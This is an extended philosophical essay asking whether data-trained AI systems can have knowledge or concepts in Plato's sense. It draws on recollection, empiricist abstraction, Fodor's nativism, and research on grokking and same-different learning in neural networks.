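Conjecture and confidence are forms of opinion. Socrates first counts thought as knowledge, but in Book VII he says it needs another name because it is clearer than opinion but less clear than knowledge. Mathematicians reason from assumptions, whereas intelligence goes back to a first principle that is not an assumption.

The allegory of the cave follows the same order. Prisoners who can't turn their heads watch shadows on a wall. One gets free and sees the carved figures that cast the shadows, then reflections outside the cave, then the things themselves and finally the sun. A classifier trained on photographs of cats would belong at the lowest level, with the shadows and reflections. A language model is harder to place, because its training text includes gossip about trials, which is a sort of copy, but also proofs.

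### The argument about AI

Plato's argument can be adapted to AI as follows, where F is a property such as being just:

1. A data-trained system learns about F only from appearances, meaning images, text and people's judgements.
2. Whatever appears F also appears not F.
3. Anything that learns about F only from such appearances can have only opinion about F.
4. So a data-trained system has only opinion about F.

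The claim that a large language model learns only from appearances is misleading if it means that its training data contain no reasons. The data very likely include the *Republic* itself, along with legal textbooks and centuries of argument about what justice is. The data on cats include descriptions of the anatomy and ancestry that photographs leave out.

Plato could reply that being given reasons is not enough for knowledge. The jurors heard arguments, and the child who could write "Theaetetus" had been given the right letters, but he denies that either had knowledge. He could add that definitions of justice in books are mostly what he calls the conventions of the many, and that they contradict one another. These are good points, but they change the question from what the training data contain to what the system does with them.

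The premise that whatever appears F also appears not F suits justice better than cats. Every example Socrates gives to the lovers of sights has an opposite, such as just and unjust or heavy and light, whereas cat has none. In a note on the passage, Paul Shorey, who translated the *Republic*, extends the argument to horses, trees and tables because they "shift and change". On that interpretation the premise also covers cats. But the argument then implies that a zoologist who spends her life observing cats has only opinions about them, which is a reason to doubt the argument as applied to cats.

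Conflicting examples can be useful even for learning about justice. One document in the training data might say it is just to return what you have borrowed, and another that it was wrong to give a madman back his sword. A system trained on both might learn that the answer depends on the owner's state of mind. With more cases it might learn more conditions, and its opinions would be true more often. Plato would object that a long list of conditions doesn't explain why returning things is just when it is just. He may be right, but a learner may also need conflicting examples to start looking for an explanation. Plato himself suggests this when he says that seeing the same finger as both large and small makes people think.

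The premise that appearances yield only opinion depends on how we read Book V. On the two-worlds reading it is true almost by definition, because opinion is our grasp of the things we perceive. But then the conclusion that AI has only opinion is not very damaging, because a judge with forty years' experience also has only opinion about the case in front of her, even if she can explain her decision perfectly.

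On Fine's reading, the premise is false as it stands. Wherever it came from, an opinion falls short of knowledge because its holder can't explain it, and someone who later finds the explanation has knowledge. Wolfsdorf's reading is more demanding, since the learner must first come to know what justice is. On that reading, the premise is true only if nobody can get from appearances to that knowledge, which is the point in dispute.

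The argument also seems to apply to most people. We learn about justice from our parents, from stories and from what happens to us and others, and few of us can say what it is. Plato accepts this. In the *Meno*, he compares successful statesmen such as Themistocles to soothsayers, who say many true things without knowing anything about them. His evidence is that these statesmen couldn't teach others to be like them. If an AI system is no worse off than they were, saying that it has only opinion is a weak criticism.

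To set AI apart from people, we would have to add that people can go on to acquire knowledge and AI systems can't. Plato thinks people can because their souls already contain the knowledge. A critic of AI who doesn't believe this needs some other reason.

The conclusion that AI has only opinion may be too generous to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the *Theaetetus* explains that for Plato, forming an opinion is a kind of speaking, which the soul can do silently with itself. Forming an opinion requires notions such as being, sameness and difference, which no sense organ provides. A person can see something green without judging that it is green. So anyone who has an opinion about whether a verdict is just must already have the concept of justice. A critic who says that AI has only opinion therefore grants that it has concepts, which a more thorough sceptic would deny.

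### ChatGPT as Plato's pupil

In *Is learning with ChatGPT really learning?*, Stolz, Winterburn and Palmer (2024) give two reasons for thinking that language models can't have what Plato calls knowledge. They argue that a program that fails as a student will also fail as a teacher. They base their description of how language models work on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

The paper's first reason for saying that AI has only opinion is that language models have no access to universals. GPT-3 represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers, called an embedding, and training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. The paper grants that this gives the model "some functional understanding of universals", and even compares the embeddings to the realm of Forms. But it argues that tokens are particulars, and that the relations between them come from the opinions of fallible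 people. Filtering out bad text would mostly leave gaps.

Neither a list of numbers nor a pattern of activity in someone's brain is the Form of Justice, and no improvement in technology will change that. According to the paper, human students have direct access to the Forms, but in Plato this depends on the theory of recollection. The objection therefore applies to present and future systems as much as to GPT-3, but it has little force for anyone who doesn't accept Plato's theory of the soul.

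The objection that AI learns from fallible opinions has weakened for mathematics and programming. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on these subjects, they can often check whether an answer is correct, so the training no longer depends entirely on what people think. For justice, developers have no comparable check and can only ask people which answer seems fairer, so the objection is about as strong there as it was in 2024.

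Stolz and colleagues' second reason is that language models don't actively work things out. They follow Tamer Nawar's reading of the jury passage, in which the jurors lack knowledge because the speaker's persuasion produced their opinion, whereas a person who knows something must get it right through their own ability. Stolz and colleagues find no such ability in a program that predicts the next word. GPT-3 does have an attention mechanism, which calculates how much each word in the input matters, but they think this is too limited to count.

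The paper's evidence is weak in places. For example, GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent but struggled to name the celebrity when given the parent, which the paper takes as a sign that language models don't understand the information they handle. But this finding concerns facts about individual people, and the paper itself says that Plato's method in the *Meno* is for general concepts, not for facts of this sort.

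Another example is that models gave better answers when users told them to take a deep breath and work step by step. The paper doubts that this gave the model time to think, partly because ChatGPT denied that the phrase helped. But a page earlier, the paper says that models are unreliable when asked about their own internal states.

The claim that a language model only predicts words is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because the training objective alone doesn't show what the trained network does. Stolz and colleagues allow that agent systems, in which a model plans its work and reviews its own performance, might come closer to what Plato wanted. They also say that the gap between human and machine awareness may narrow as developers build more visual information into the models.

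Both kinds of system are now common, and many models write out long sequences of intermediate steps before answering. This helps with one of the jurors' two problems, the lack of time, but not with their reliance on hearsay, because a model that reasons for an hour about a robbery is still relying on what others have said. Whether hearsay is also a problem for learning what justice *is* seems less clear, since nobody is an eyewitness to that. The paper's requirement that the learner work things out for itself still needs an answer, and later systems may or may not meet it.

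### What it would take to have more than opinion

If we set aside the two-worlds reading, Plato's distinction does not rule out knowledge in a machine merely because the machine learned from data, though knowledge requires more than correct answers.

One is an account that covers all just acts and no unjust ones. The rule that justice means returning what you borrowed fails this test, because it would be wrong to return a sword to an owner who has gone mad. For cats, a zoological definition might be enough, and any system trained on an encyclopedia could probably recite one.

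A system can easily recite an explanation, so it must also be able to use it. The child who could write "Theaetetus" showed that he lacked knowledge when he misspelled "Theodorus". We can similarly test a system on cases unlike those in its training data and see whether its explanation leads it to the right answers. We can also ask whether the reasons it gives produced its judgement, or whether it would have reached the same judgement without them.

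The last requirement is stability. People's opinions can run away when people forget them. A trained model's weights normally stay the same between conversations, so its opinions would have to run away differently. The model might call an act just, then call the same act unjust when someone rewords the question or objects without giving a new reason. A person who had tied the opinion down would change it only for a better argument.

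## Whether a general idea can be learned from instances

Plato thinks the reasoning that turns a true opinion into knowledge recovers something the soul already knew, so he calls it recollection. If he is right, experience alone can't give anyone a general idea such as equality or justice. He argues for recollection with a geometry lesson in the *Meno* and the example of equal sticks in the *Phaedo*.

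### Meno's paradox and the geometry lesson

After Socrates has refuted several definitions of virtue, Meno asks how anyone can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, which *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* sets out roughly as follows:

1. For any F, a person either knows F or doesn't.
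2. Anyone who knows F can't inquire about F, since there is nothing left to find out.
3. Anyone who doesn't know F can't inquire about F either, since nothing guides the search.
4. So nobody can inquire about anything.

The argument treats knowing as all or nothing. A detective who knows that someone poisoned the tea, but not who, knows enough to start looking. Plato's solution is similar: a belief about F can be enough to begin an inquiry.

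Meno's paradox is harder to escape for someone who wants to learn a concept from its instances. According to a footnote in an MIT OpenCourseWare edition of the *Meno*, we must already know in some sense what a thing is before we can pick out its instances and look for what they share.

An image classifier avoids the paradox because people have already picked out the cats. According to *Belief, Knowledge, and Learning in Plato's Middle Dialogues* (1983), the paradox concerns inquiries that learners start themselves with whatever resources they have. A classifier is more like a pupil with a teacher. But the same question applies to the people who labelled the pictures, since they also had to learn what cats are.

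In Plato's text, Socrates questions a slave boy from Meno's household who has never studied geometry, to show that inquiry is possible. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy says twice as long. Socrates has him work out that this gives 4 × 4 = 16 square feet instead of 8. The boy then tries three feet, which gives 9, and admits that he doesn't know.

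Socrates puts four of the small squares together into one large square and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each small square. Each half is 2 square feet, so the tilted square has an area of 8 square feet. Its side is the diagonal of the original square, and its length is √8, or about 2.83 feet, which cannot be written exactly as a fraction. Socrates had told the boy that he could point to the line if he would rather not calculate.

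Socrates says that the boy's answers were all his own and that nobody had taught him geometry, so the true opinions must have been in him already. He adds that these opinions are still like a dream, and that the boy will need to answer the same questions many times, in different forms, before he has knowledge.

The boy can see that each diagonal halves a square and can count the halves, so he doesn't have to take Socrates' word for the answer, even though Socrates draws the diagonals and asks leading questions. The boy seems to bring to the lesson an ability to count, halve and compare, which explains his success without supposing that the theorem was already inside him. He also knew Greek and knew what a square was before the lesson started, and the lesson doesn't show how he learned either.

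### The equal sticks

In Plato's *Phaedo* (1914 translation), Socrates asks where our idea of equality comes from. His argument runs as follows:

1. There is such a thing as equality, over and above equal sticks and stones, and we know what it is.
2. Equal sticks can appear equal in one respect and unequal in another without changing. Equality never appears to be inequality. So equality is not the same thing as the sticks.
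3. Seeing equal sticks makes us think of equality, and when perceiving one thing brings a different thing to mind, we are recollecting.
4. We also think that the sticks fall short of equality.
5. Nobody can think that one thing falls short of another without already knowing the other.
6. So we knew equality before we first saw equal things and thought that they fell short of it.
7. We have been able to see and hear since birth. So we knew equality before we were born.

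Socrates says the argument applies equally to beauty, goodness, justice and holiness. He doesn't mention animals, and the second step would be hard to repeat for cats, since a cat never also looks like the opposite of a cat.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the second step. As *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* notes, Plato has shown only that equality and the sticks are not identical. We might still learn about equality from them. The rules of chess are not identical with any game of chess, but a child can learn them by watching games. Socrates even grants that we come to think of equality through sight or touch.

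The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about falling short. The claim is convincing for Socrates' example of a portrait, since we can't say that a picture is a poor likeness of his friend Simmias unless we know what Simmias looks like. Equality may be different. Suppose we measure two sticks that look equal and find that they differ by a millimetre, then find a difference between another pair using a finer ruler. We could then form the idea of two sticks whose lengths would show no difference however finely we measured them. We would have reached the standard by noticing differences and imagining them gone.

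Plato's best reply seems to be that anyone who notices a difference must already have some grasp of sameness. He would then have to show that a creature's built-in ability to compare two lengths amounts to knowing what equality is.

The last step has a separate problem. Plato has shown, at most, that we knew equality before we first saw equal things *and judged that they fell short*, but he treats this as showing that we knew it before we first saw anything. Children see things for several years before they make judgements of this kind, and they could learn what equality is during that time.

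Being born with the knowledge wouldn't explain where it came from either. If the soul learned what equality is by looking at the Form before birth, not all learning is recollection. If the soul has always known, as Socrates suggests at the end of the geometry lesson, nothing explains how it came to know.

### Who recollects?

Scholars disagree about what Plato's theory of recollection is meant to explain. The broad reading, long the more common one, is that it explains all use of concepts. On this view, seeing two sticks as equal already involves applying the concept of equality, which requires latent knowledge of the Form. Dominic Scott and Christopher Bobonich defend a narrower reading, in which recollection explains only how philosophers come to know Forms, and everyone else gets their concepts from perception and conversation.

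*Recollection and Experience* (1996), a review of Scott's book of the same name, explains his comparison with Demaratus, a Greek who sent a secret message under the wax of a writing tablet. In the comparison, ordinary experience is the writing on the wax, and only those who scrape the wax off find the message underneath.

The *Phaedo* gives some support to both readings. Simmias agrees that "we" know what equality is, which sounds like everyone. A little later he agrees that people who know something can give an account of it. But he fears that once Socrates dies that day, nobody alive will be able to give a proper account of the things they have been discussing.

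Each reading has problems. If people assemble their concepts from experience, one person may form the concept of beauty from pale skin and another from bright colours, and *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* doubts that they would then share a concept. The reviewer of Scott's book objects that if innate Forms do nothing until we start philosophising, nothing would make us start. The broad reading has trouble with the fourth step about the sticks. If we have to compare them with equality in order to recollect it, we must already have it in mind, which leaves nothing to recollect.

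On the broad reading, a data-trained system couldn't bring anything under a concept such as equality or justice, because it has had no previous existence in which to see the Forms. Its success at sorting things would need some other explanation. On the narrow reading, it could acquire these concepts from text and pictures, as most people acquire theirs, but it could go no further because it would have no latent knowledge to recollect. An empiricist who wants to show that it can go further has to explain how experience produces general ideas.

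### Abstraction from Aristotle to Hume

In the last chapter of his *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle tried to explain how a general idea can be learned from instances. Animals perceive things, and in some animals the perception lasts as a memory. Many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience a universal "comes to rest" in the soul. He compares the process to soldiers fleeing a battle. One man makes a stand, then another, until the army is back in formation. The mind then repeats the process at a higher level, going from particular kinds of animal to animal in general.

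Aristotle didn't think learning a general idea from instances requires hidden knowledge. The MIT footnote describes the grasp of first principles, in his view, as a capacity that falls short of actually knowing them. Scott thinks the chapter is about scientific knowledge, not how we get ordinary concepts, but he agrees that for Aristotle one leads gradually to the other.

The chapter says little about how the universal comes to rest in the soul. Aristotle says that although we perceive a particular man, Callias, our perception is of the universal "man". If perception already picks out the universal, learning from instances is easy to explain, but Plato would ask how perception can do that.

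The English philosopher John Locke held that we begin with ideas of particular things and form general ideas by leaving out what distinguishes them. A child who knows several people, for example, drops what is peculiar to each and keeps what they share. Locke's account ran into difficulty with triangles, because he wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither right-angled nor equilateral nor scalene (having three unequal sides), but "all and none of these at once".

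George Berkeley replied that he could not form such an idea, and he doubted that two children must have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies" before they can chat about their sugar-plums. He held that we think about triangles in general by using one triangle to stand for the rest, and that a proof about that triangle applies to the others as long as the proof never mentions its particular size or angles.

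David Hume accepted this and tried to explain how one triangle can stand for all of them. When we hear the word "triangle" we picture one, perhaps an equilateral triangle, but we are also ready to picture others. If someone then claims that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, the scalene and isosceles triangles (with only two equal sides) "crowd in upon us" and we see that the claim is false. This improves on Berkeley because it explains how we notice when our example has misled us. But Hume couldn't say how the mind finds the right counterexamples at the right moment, and attributed this to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

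### Filtering and pooling

In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that deep convolutional neural networks, which recognize images by processing them in many stages, show how general ideas can be learned from instances without appealing to magic. He thinks each stage turns a picture of a particular thing into a format that is less affected by "nuisance variation", which means differences such as position, size and pose that don't change what kind of thing it is. He calls this process transformational abstraction.

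In a toy example of the two main operations, a picture is a single row of seven dots, each dark (0) or light (1). A filter subtracts the left dot from the right dot in each neighbouring pair, and the network replaces any negative result with 0. The result is 1 wherever dark changes to light from left to right, which is a kind of edge. Pooling then divides the six results into two groups of three and keeps only the largest number in each.

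| Row of dots | After filtering | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 |

The first two rows differ but give the same result after pooling, which preserves the fact that there is an edge on the left but loses its exact position. In the third row the edge has moved too far to give that result. If another stage pools the two remaining numbers, the first three rows all give 1 and the last gives 0, so a 1 now means roughly "there is an edge somewhere". In a real network, training sets the filters, and later stages apply new filters to the results of earlier ones, so the network can combine edges into corners and corners into shapes.

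This suggests a sensible version of what Locke wrote about triangles. A network could pool the outputs of three filters, one each for sharp corners, right angles and blunt corners. The pooled output would be high for any of these without being a picture of a corner that is both sharp and blunt. Buckner thinks such networks also help us understand the move from a general category back to particular examples, which was Hume's problem. Programs that draw a new cat every time someone types "cat" now routinely do something like this.

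One of Buckner's examples is AlphaGo, the program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. It combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. With the search turned off, it still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games each turn. A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, so most positions in these games must have been new to the network, and it can't have won by remembering them. Its success doesn't show that it had the concepts human experts use, such as "influence".

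Buckner is explaining only how a system could form general categories of its own. He says he is not claiming that networks have concepts in Frege's sense, which would require shared standards of correctness. His account doesn't fit many newer vision systems as well, because they use transformers, a kind of network with no built-in pooling.

Pooling also doesn't determine which differences are irrelevant. Position is irrelevant to whether something is a cat, but it is all that matters to whether one thing is to the left of another. In a classifier, people determine which differences matter through the way they build the network and the labels they give it. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, raised a similar objection to empiricist theories of abstraction in general. Any two things are alike in some respects, so we need to know which respect counts before we can group things by likeness,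 and that seems to be the general idea we were trying to explain.

### Fodor's argument

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor used a similar worry to argue that nobody can learn a new basic concept. Psychologists often describe concept learning as guessing and checking. In a typical experiment, people see cards, some of which the experimenter calls "flurg", and have to work out what the word means. Someone might guess that a card is flurg if it is green, and change the guess after seeing a green card that isn't flurg.

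Fodor pointed out that nobody can guess that the cards called "flurg" are green without already having the concept GREEN. If "flurg" just means green, the person has learned a new word for an old concept. In general, to learn a concept C by testing hypotheses, a learner has to consider the hypothesis that things are C if they are such-and-such. That hypothesis is right only if "such-and-such" expresses the same concept as C, in which case the learner already had C.

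This allows for learning complex concepts by combining simpler ones, such as VIXEN from FEMALE and FOX. But Fodor thought that very few everyday concepts have definitions of this kind. He concluded that most of them are innate, apparently including CARBURETTOR, and many people have taken that implication as a reason to think his argument is flawed.

Eric Margolis rejects the assumption that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. On his account, a child notices the typical look of cats and assumes that some hidden nature makes them look that way. The child then has a mental symbol that responds to cats, without ever needing to consider a hypothesis containing CAT. The psychologist Susan Carey gives a different answer for number concepts. Children first learn to recite "one, two, three" as an almost meaningless list, and only later learn what the words mean by matching them to small groups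 of objects.

When a neural network learns from a picture of a cat, a rule shifts the network's weights slightly to reduce its error. The network never contains a sentence about what cats are that it then accepts or rejects. It can therefore learn from examples to sort pictures reliably without testing hypotheses, though sorting alone doesn't show that it has the concept CAT.

Fodor's defenders can correctly answer that the designer has already fixed what the network could ever compute, and that training only chooses among these possibilities. But being able to acquire a concept is not the same as having it, just as a piano's ability to produce every piece written for it does not make composing unnecessary. *The end of radical concept nativism* also argues that Fodor's case depends on confusions about expressive power and about what it is to possess a concept.

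### Is inductive bias innate knowledge?

Husserl's objection is at least right that a learner with no preference among rules would learn nothing general. If things differ in ten yes-or-no properties, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations. A learner who has seen 1,000 of them, all correctly labelled, has not seen the other 24, so 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, different rules fit those examples. Exactly half of these rules classify any given unseen combination as an instance of the concept. To make any prediction, the learner must favour some rules over others for reasons that don't come from the examples.

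A learning system's inductive bias is its preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In a convolutional network, the same filter passes over every part of the picture, so what it learns about edges in one corner applies in the others. The training method adds further preferences. For example, engineers often use weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours solutions that work with small weights.

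Buckner points out that no serious empiricist now believes the mind starts as a blank slate, since a mind without memory or attention would learn nothing from experience. He thinks the dispute is about whether general categories come mostly from mechanisms specific to a subject, such as a built-in faculty for geometry, or from ones that work for any subject. New Books Network's *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* places the view in his 2024 book of the same name between the blank slate and innate faculties for particular subjects. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, gives his name for this position, "DoGMA", short for Domain General Modular Architecture.

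Inductive bias is very different from the innate knowledge Plato described. He thought that the soul contains truths that the right questions can draw out, whereas no questioning could draw the angles of a triangle, let alone the nature of justice, out of an untrained network. Inductive bias is closer to a weaker kind of innateness that Scott discusses in connection with Aristotle and the Stoics, a disposition to form certain concepts given the right experience. Even this comparison may be too strong, since the same convolutional network will learn to sort cats, tumours or handwritten digits, depending on the pictures it is trained on.

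The Platonist would have a better case, though, if a bias favoured one particular concept. Equality is the concept to check, since networks might have a built-in way to compare two things.

### Same and different

A filter that responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge or an ear, can't detect whether two shapes are identical, because identical shapes can have any pattern. A 4 × 4 grid of black and white squares has 65,536 possible patterns, and any of them can appear twice. A system that memorises what pairs of identical patterns look like will fail when it sees a pair with a new pattern.

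In *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018), Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre trained convolutional networks to classify pictures either by whether the shapes in them were the same or by how the shapes were arranged. The networks learned the arrangement tasks easily but had trouble with sameness, especially when the pictures were larger or contained more shapes. The researchers concluded that the networks were learning by rote. A network that received each shape separately did much better, so separating the shapes may have been harder for the networks than comparing them.

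Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues got much better results in 2023 with networks already trained on large image collections. After further training on pairs of shapes, some transformers judged almost perfectly whether two shapes were the same, even in kinds of picture that the further training had not included. They did best when the further training used shapes without colour or texture, which fits the tendency of vision networks to rely on texture when they can.

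In 2024, Michael Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues looked inside such networks and often found two stages, one that records the features of each object and another that compares the objects. A failure at either stage could stop the network from finding a general solution. The presence of both stages is better evidence of a general solution than accuracy alone, because a network that had memorised pairs would not need a separate comparison stage.

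The psychologist David Premack introduced a harder version of the task in 1983. The learner sees two pairs and must say whether the same relation holds in both. AA and BB match because the items in each pair are the same, and AB and CD match because the items in each pair are different, but AA and BC don't match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that generalises on this task after ordinary training, but only if each item is represented by a pattern spread over many units. If each item had its own unit, a new item would activate a unit whose connections training had never adjusted.

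The paper also argues that the network follows the obvious procedure of classifying each pair as same or different and then comparing the two results. No single unit stands for "the first pair is the same", so researchers have to translate the network's overlapping internal states before they can see the procedure.

A Platonist can object to these results that the successful vision networks had seen a huge number of images before they were trained to recognize sameness, so they may have been drawing on something they already had. But whatever they had came from data in an earlier stage of training, whereas Plato thought the soul brought such knowledge from a previous life.

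The other, more serious objection is that the designers of transformers perhaps built equality in, because the attention mechanism compares every part of the input with every other part. This is partly right, and it may explain why transformers do well. But the network still has to learn that the question is about sameness, and which differences to ignore. In 2025, Max Gupta and colleagues reported that convolutional networks, which have no such mechanism, could generalise the same-different relation after training on many related tasks, each with only a few examples. So the built-in comparison seems helpful but not essential.

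People, like neural networks, may generalise from instances in more than one way. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) distinguishes geometric generalisation from algebraic generalisation, which is more like reasoning step by step. The researchers gave people and large language models the same problems, and the paper's predictions about the two strategies held for both. In small networks they trained themselves, they could interfere with the mechanism behind one strategy separately from the other. A person or network that gives the right answer about a new pair may therefore have reached it by either strategy.

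### From memorised sums to a method

A network can also go from memorising instances to using a general method during a single training run. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks sometimes memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly start to get them right. They called this "grokking".

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the data, but took nearly ten times as long to become reliable on the rest.

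An ordinary clock shows how its method works. To add 5 hours to 9 o'clock, turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. Nine becomes 270° and five becomes 150°. The network doesn't store angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them by rules from school trigonometry:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0 − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° × cos 150° + cos 270° × sin 150° = (−1 × −0.87) + 0 = 0.87

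The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network then gives each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1. The answer 3 scores 0.87, and the answer 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

On a single clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers would get almost the same score, so the network uses several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. Nobody programmed this method. When Nanda and colleagues removed the few speeds that the method needs, the network failed, which is good evidence that it was using them.

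They also found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The clock method developed gradually while the network was still answering from memory, and accuracy jumped when training removed what was left of the memorised sums. Weight decay, which pushes a network towards small weights, played a large part in this. In later work, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained that a general method can work with smaller weights than a long list of memorised answers, so weight decay eventually favours it. They correctly predicted that a network which had found the method would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough set of sums.

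Networks can also learn solutions other than the clock. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that small changes to the network's design can produce a different procedure, which they named the "pizza". Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the two are versions of one more abstract algorithm. The same year, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models use something like the clock for ordinary addition, so the method also appears outside tiny networks trained on one task.

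Grokking is a clear counterexample to the claim that instances can teach only instances. The network was trained on fewer than 4,000 sums and learned a procedure that covers all 12,769. Its inductive bias toward small weights helped it learn that procedure, but that bias isn't specific to addition. The procedure is still narrow. The network has one input for each number from 0 to 112, so it can't represent 113, and it can't apply what it has learned to counting.

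## Sorting, inferring and combining as tests of having a concept

The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock can't tell that 5 is more than 3, so most people would hesitate to say that it has the concept of addition. Philosophers explaining what such a system lacks usually say that someone who has a concept can also draw conclusions with it and combine it with other concepts in new thoughts.

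### Parrots and thermometers

The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that reliable sorting isn't enough for having a concept. His example is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any person would. A thermometer responds just as reliably to temperature. Iron sorts its surroundings into wet and dry by rusting in the wet ones, but nobody thinks that iron has the concept of wetness.

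Brandom was developing an idea of Wilfrid Sellars, who argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that nobody can have the concept GREEN without having many other concepts. A small child who says "That's red" can conclude that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green. The parrot doesn't treat its squawk as a reason for believing anything else.

An image classifier is much like the parrot. When it gives a picture a 97% probability of showing a cat, it doesn't conclude that the picture shows something alive. In many classifiers, a high score for "cat" does count against "dog", but this is because their designers made the probabilities of hundreds of labels add up to 1, whatever the labels mean. If "animal" were also on the list, a high score for "cat" would count against it too, although every cat is an animal.

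Sorting by eye isn't necessary for having a concept either, since people blind from birth can have the concept of a cat. A sorting test for justice is hard to set up, because someone has to decide which verdicts are just before marking a system's answers, and people who all have the concept will disagree about some verdicts.

### What follows from "it is a cat"

Someone who hears that a cat is in the box can conclude that an animal is in the box and that the box isn't empty. Nobody learns such conclusions one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Daniel Dennett's example that most people believe zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, though they have never thought about it. A good test of inferring should therefore include questions that probably haven't been asked before, such as whether a cat would fit in a teapot.

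The parrot comparison fits classifiers better than language models. A language model that produces the word "cat" can also produce sentences about what follows from something being a cat, what would be evidence for it and what would rule it out. Brandom's objection was that the parrot's response has no connections with other responses, so a critic who dismisses these sentences as more parroting needs a different objection.

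It is hard to say which inferences a thinker must be able to draw to have a concept. A vet can infer far more from "it is a cat" than a three-year-old can. If the concept depended on all the inferences a person would draw, the vet and the child would have different concepts, and so would almost any two people. The alternative is that it depends on only some of those inferences, but then we need a way to tell which ones.

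People can also get important inferences wrong. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is mistaken, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, but his doctor would naturally take him to have a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about something else. George Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, therefore distinguishes two ways of having a concept. The patient has the concept of arthritis "nominally", because he has beliefs that involve it. Someone has a concept fully only if their understanding of it has no errors or gaps. Thinking thoughts that contain a concept requires only nominal possession, so a language model that makes some bad inferences about justice could still have the concept.

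Christopher Peacocke tries to state exactly which inferences matter, one concept at a time. His simplest example is the concept AND. To have it, a thinker must find these steps compelling:

- from "it is raining" and "it is cold", to "it is raining and it is cold"
- from "it is raining and it is cold", to "it is raining"
- from "it is raining and it is cold", to "it is cold"

The thinker must also find the steps compelling in themselves, without working them out from anything else. Peacocke requires that the condition not take the thinker's grasp of the concept for granted, because a condition that said the thinker must understand AND would be useless.

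A language model easily produces the right conclusions in these cases, though it is less clear what it would mean for a model to find them compelling. Peacocke's condition for a concept we apply by looking, such as ROUND, refers to the thinker's experience of round things, which a system trained only on text doesn't have. There is no agreed possession condition for CAT or JUSTICE, and until there is, we can't use Peacocke's theory to decide whether a machine has these concepts.

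### Bealer's test of reliable intuitions

Bealer objects that Peacocke's approach covers only particular concepts or families of concepts. He wants to say what it is to understand any concept at all. He starts from a Platonist view, on which concepts don't depend on minds and would exist even if they applied to nothing. Part of his case comes from logic. It is a logical truth that triangles are triangles, but not that triangles are trilaterals (figures with three sides), even though the same figures are both. So logic has to distinguish the two propositions, and Bealer thinks it has to do so before any appeal to psychology. He also uses a separate argument, about things that might have existed but don't, to argue that propositions and concepts are independent of minds.

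He thinks that understanding a concept consists in having reliable intuitions, not in any mystical contact with it. By an intuition he means a conscious episode in which something seems true. For example, when people first meet the rule that "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B", it often seems neither true nor false, and then after a moment it suddenly seems true. An intuition differs from a belief because a false principle can go on seeming true after we have learned that it is false, just as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer after we have measured both and found them equal.

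Bealer's example is the concept of a polygon. Suppose a woman understands this concept completely, except perhaps for whether it includes triangles and rectangles or only figures with five or more sides. She considers whether a triangle could be a polygon. If her mind is working normally and she really understands the concept, it will seem to her that a triangle could be one, because that is the truth.

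This first version is too simple, because people who understand a concept may still be tired or not very clever. Bealer therefore describes a longer process. The thinker collects intuitions about cases and principles, looks for the theory that best fits them, tests it against further intuitions and then starts again. Along the way, she learns new concepts and tries to remove the influence of what Bealer, like Plato, calls *doxa*. An answer is stable if, past some point, it would stay the same however intelligent she became and however many concepts she added. On Bealer's account, someone who understands a concept could in principle reach the truth about it this way, and every stable answer would be true.

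The test only requires that someone in the thinker's position could answer correctly. Bealer imagines a tribe whose members fall asleep whenever anyone asks them to consider the test question. They may still understand the concept, because they would answer correctly if someone cured them.

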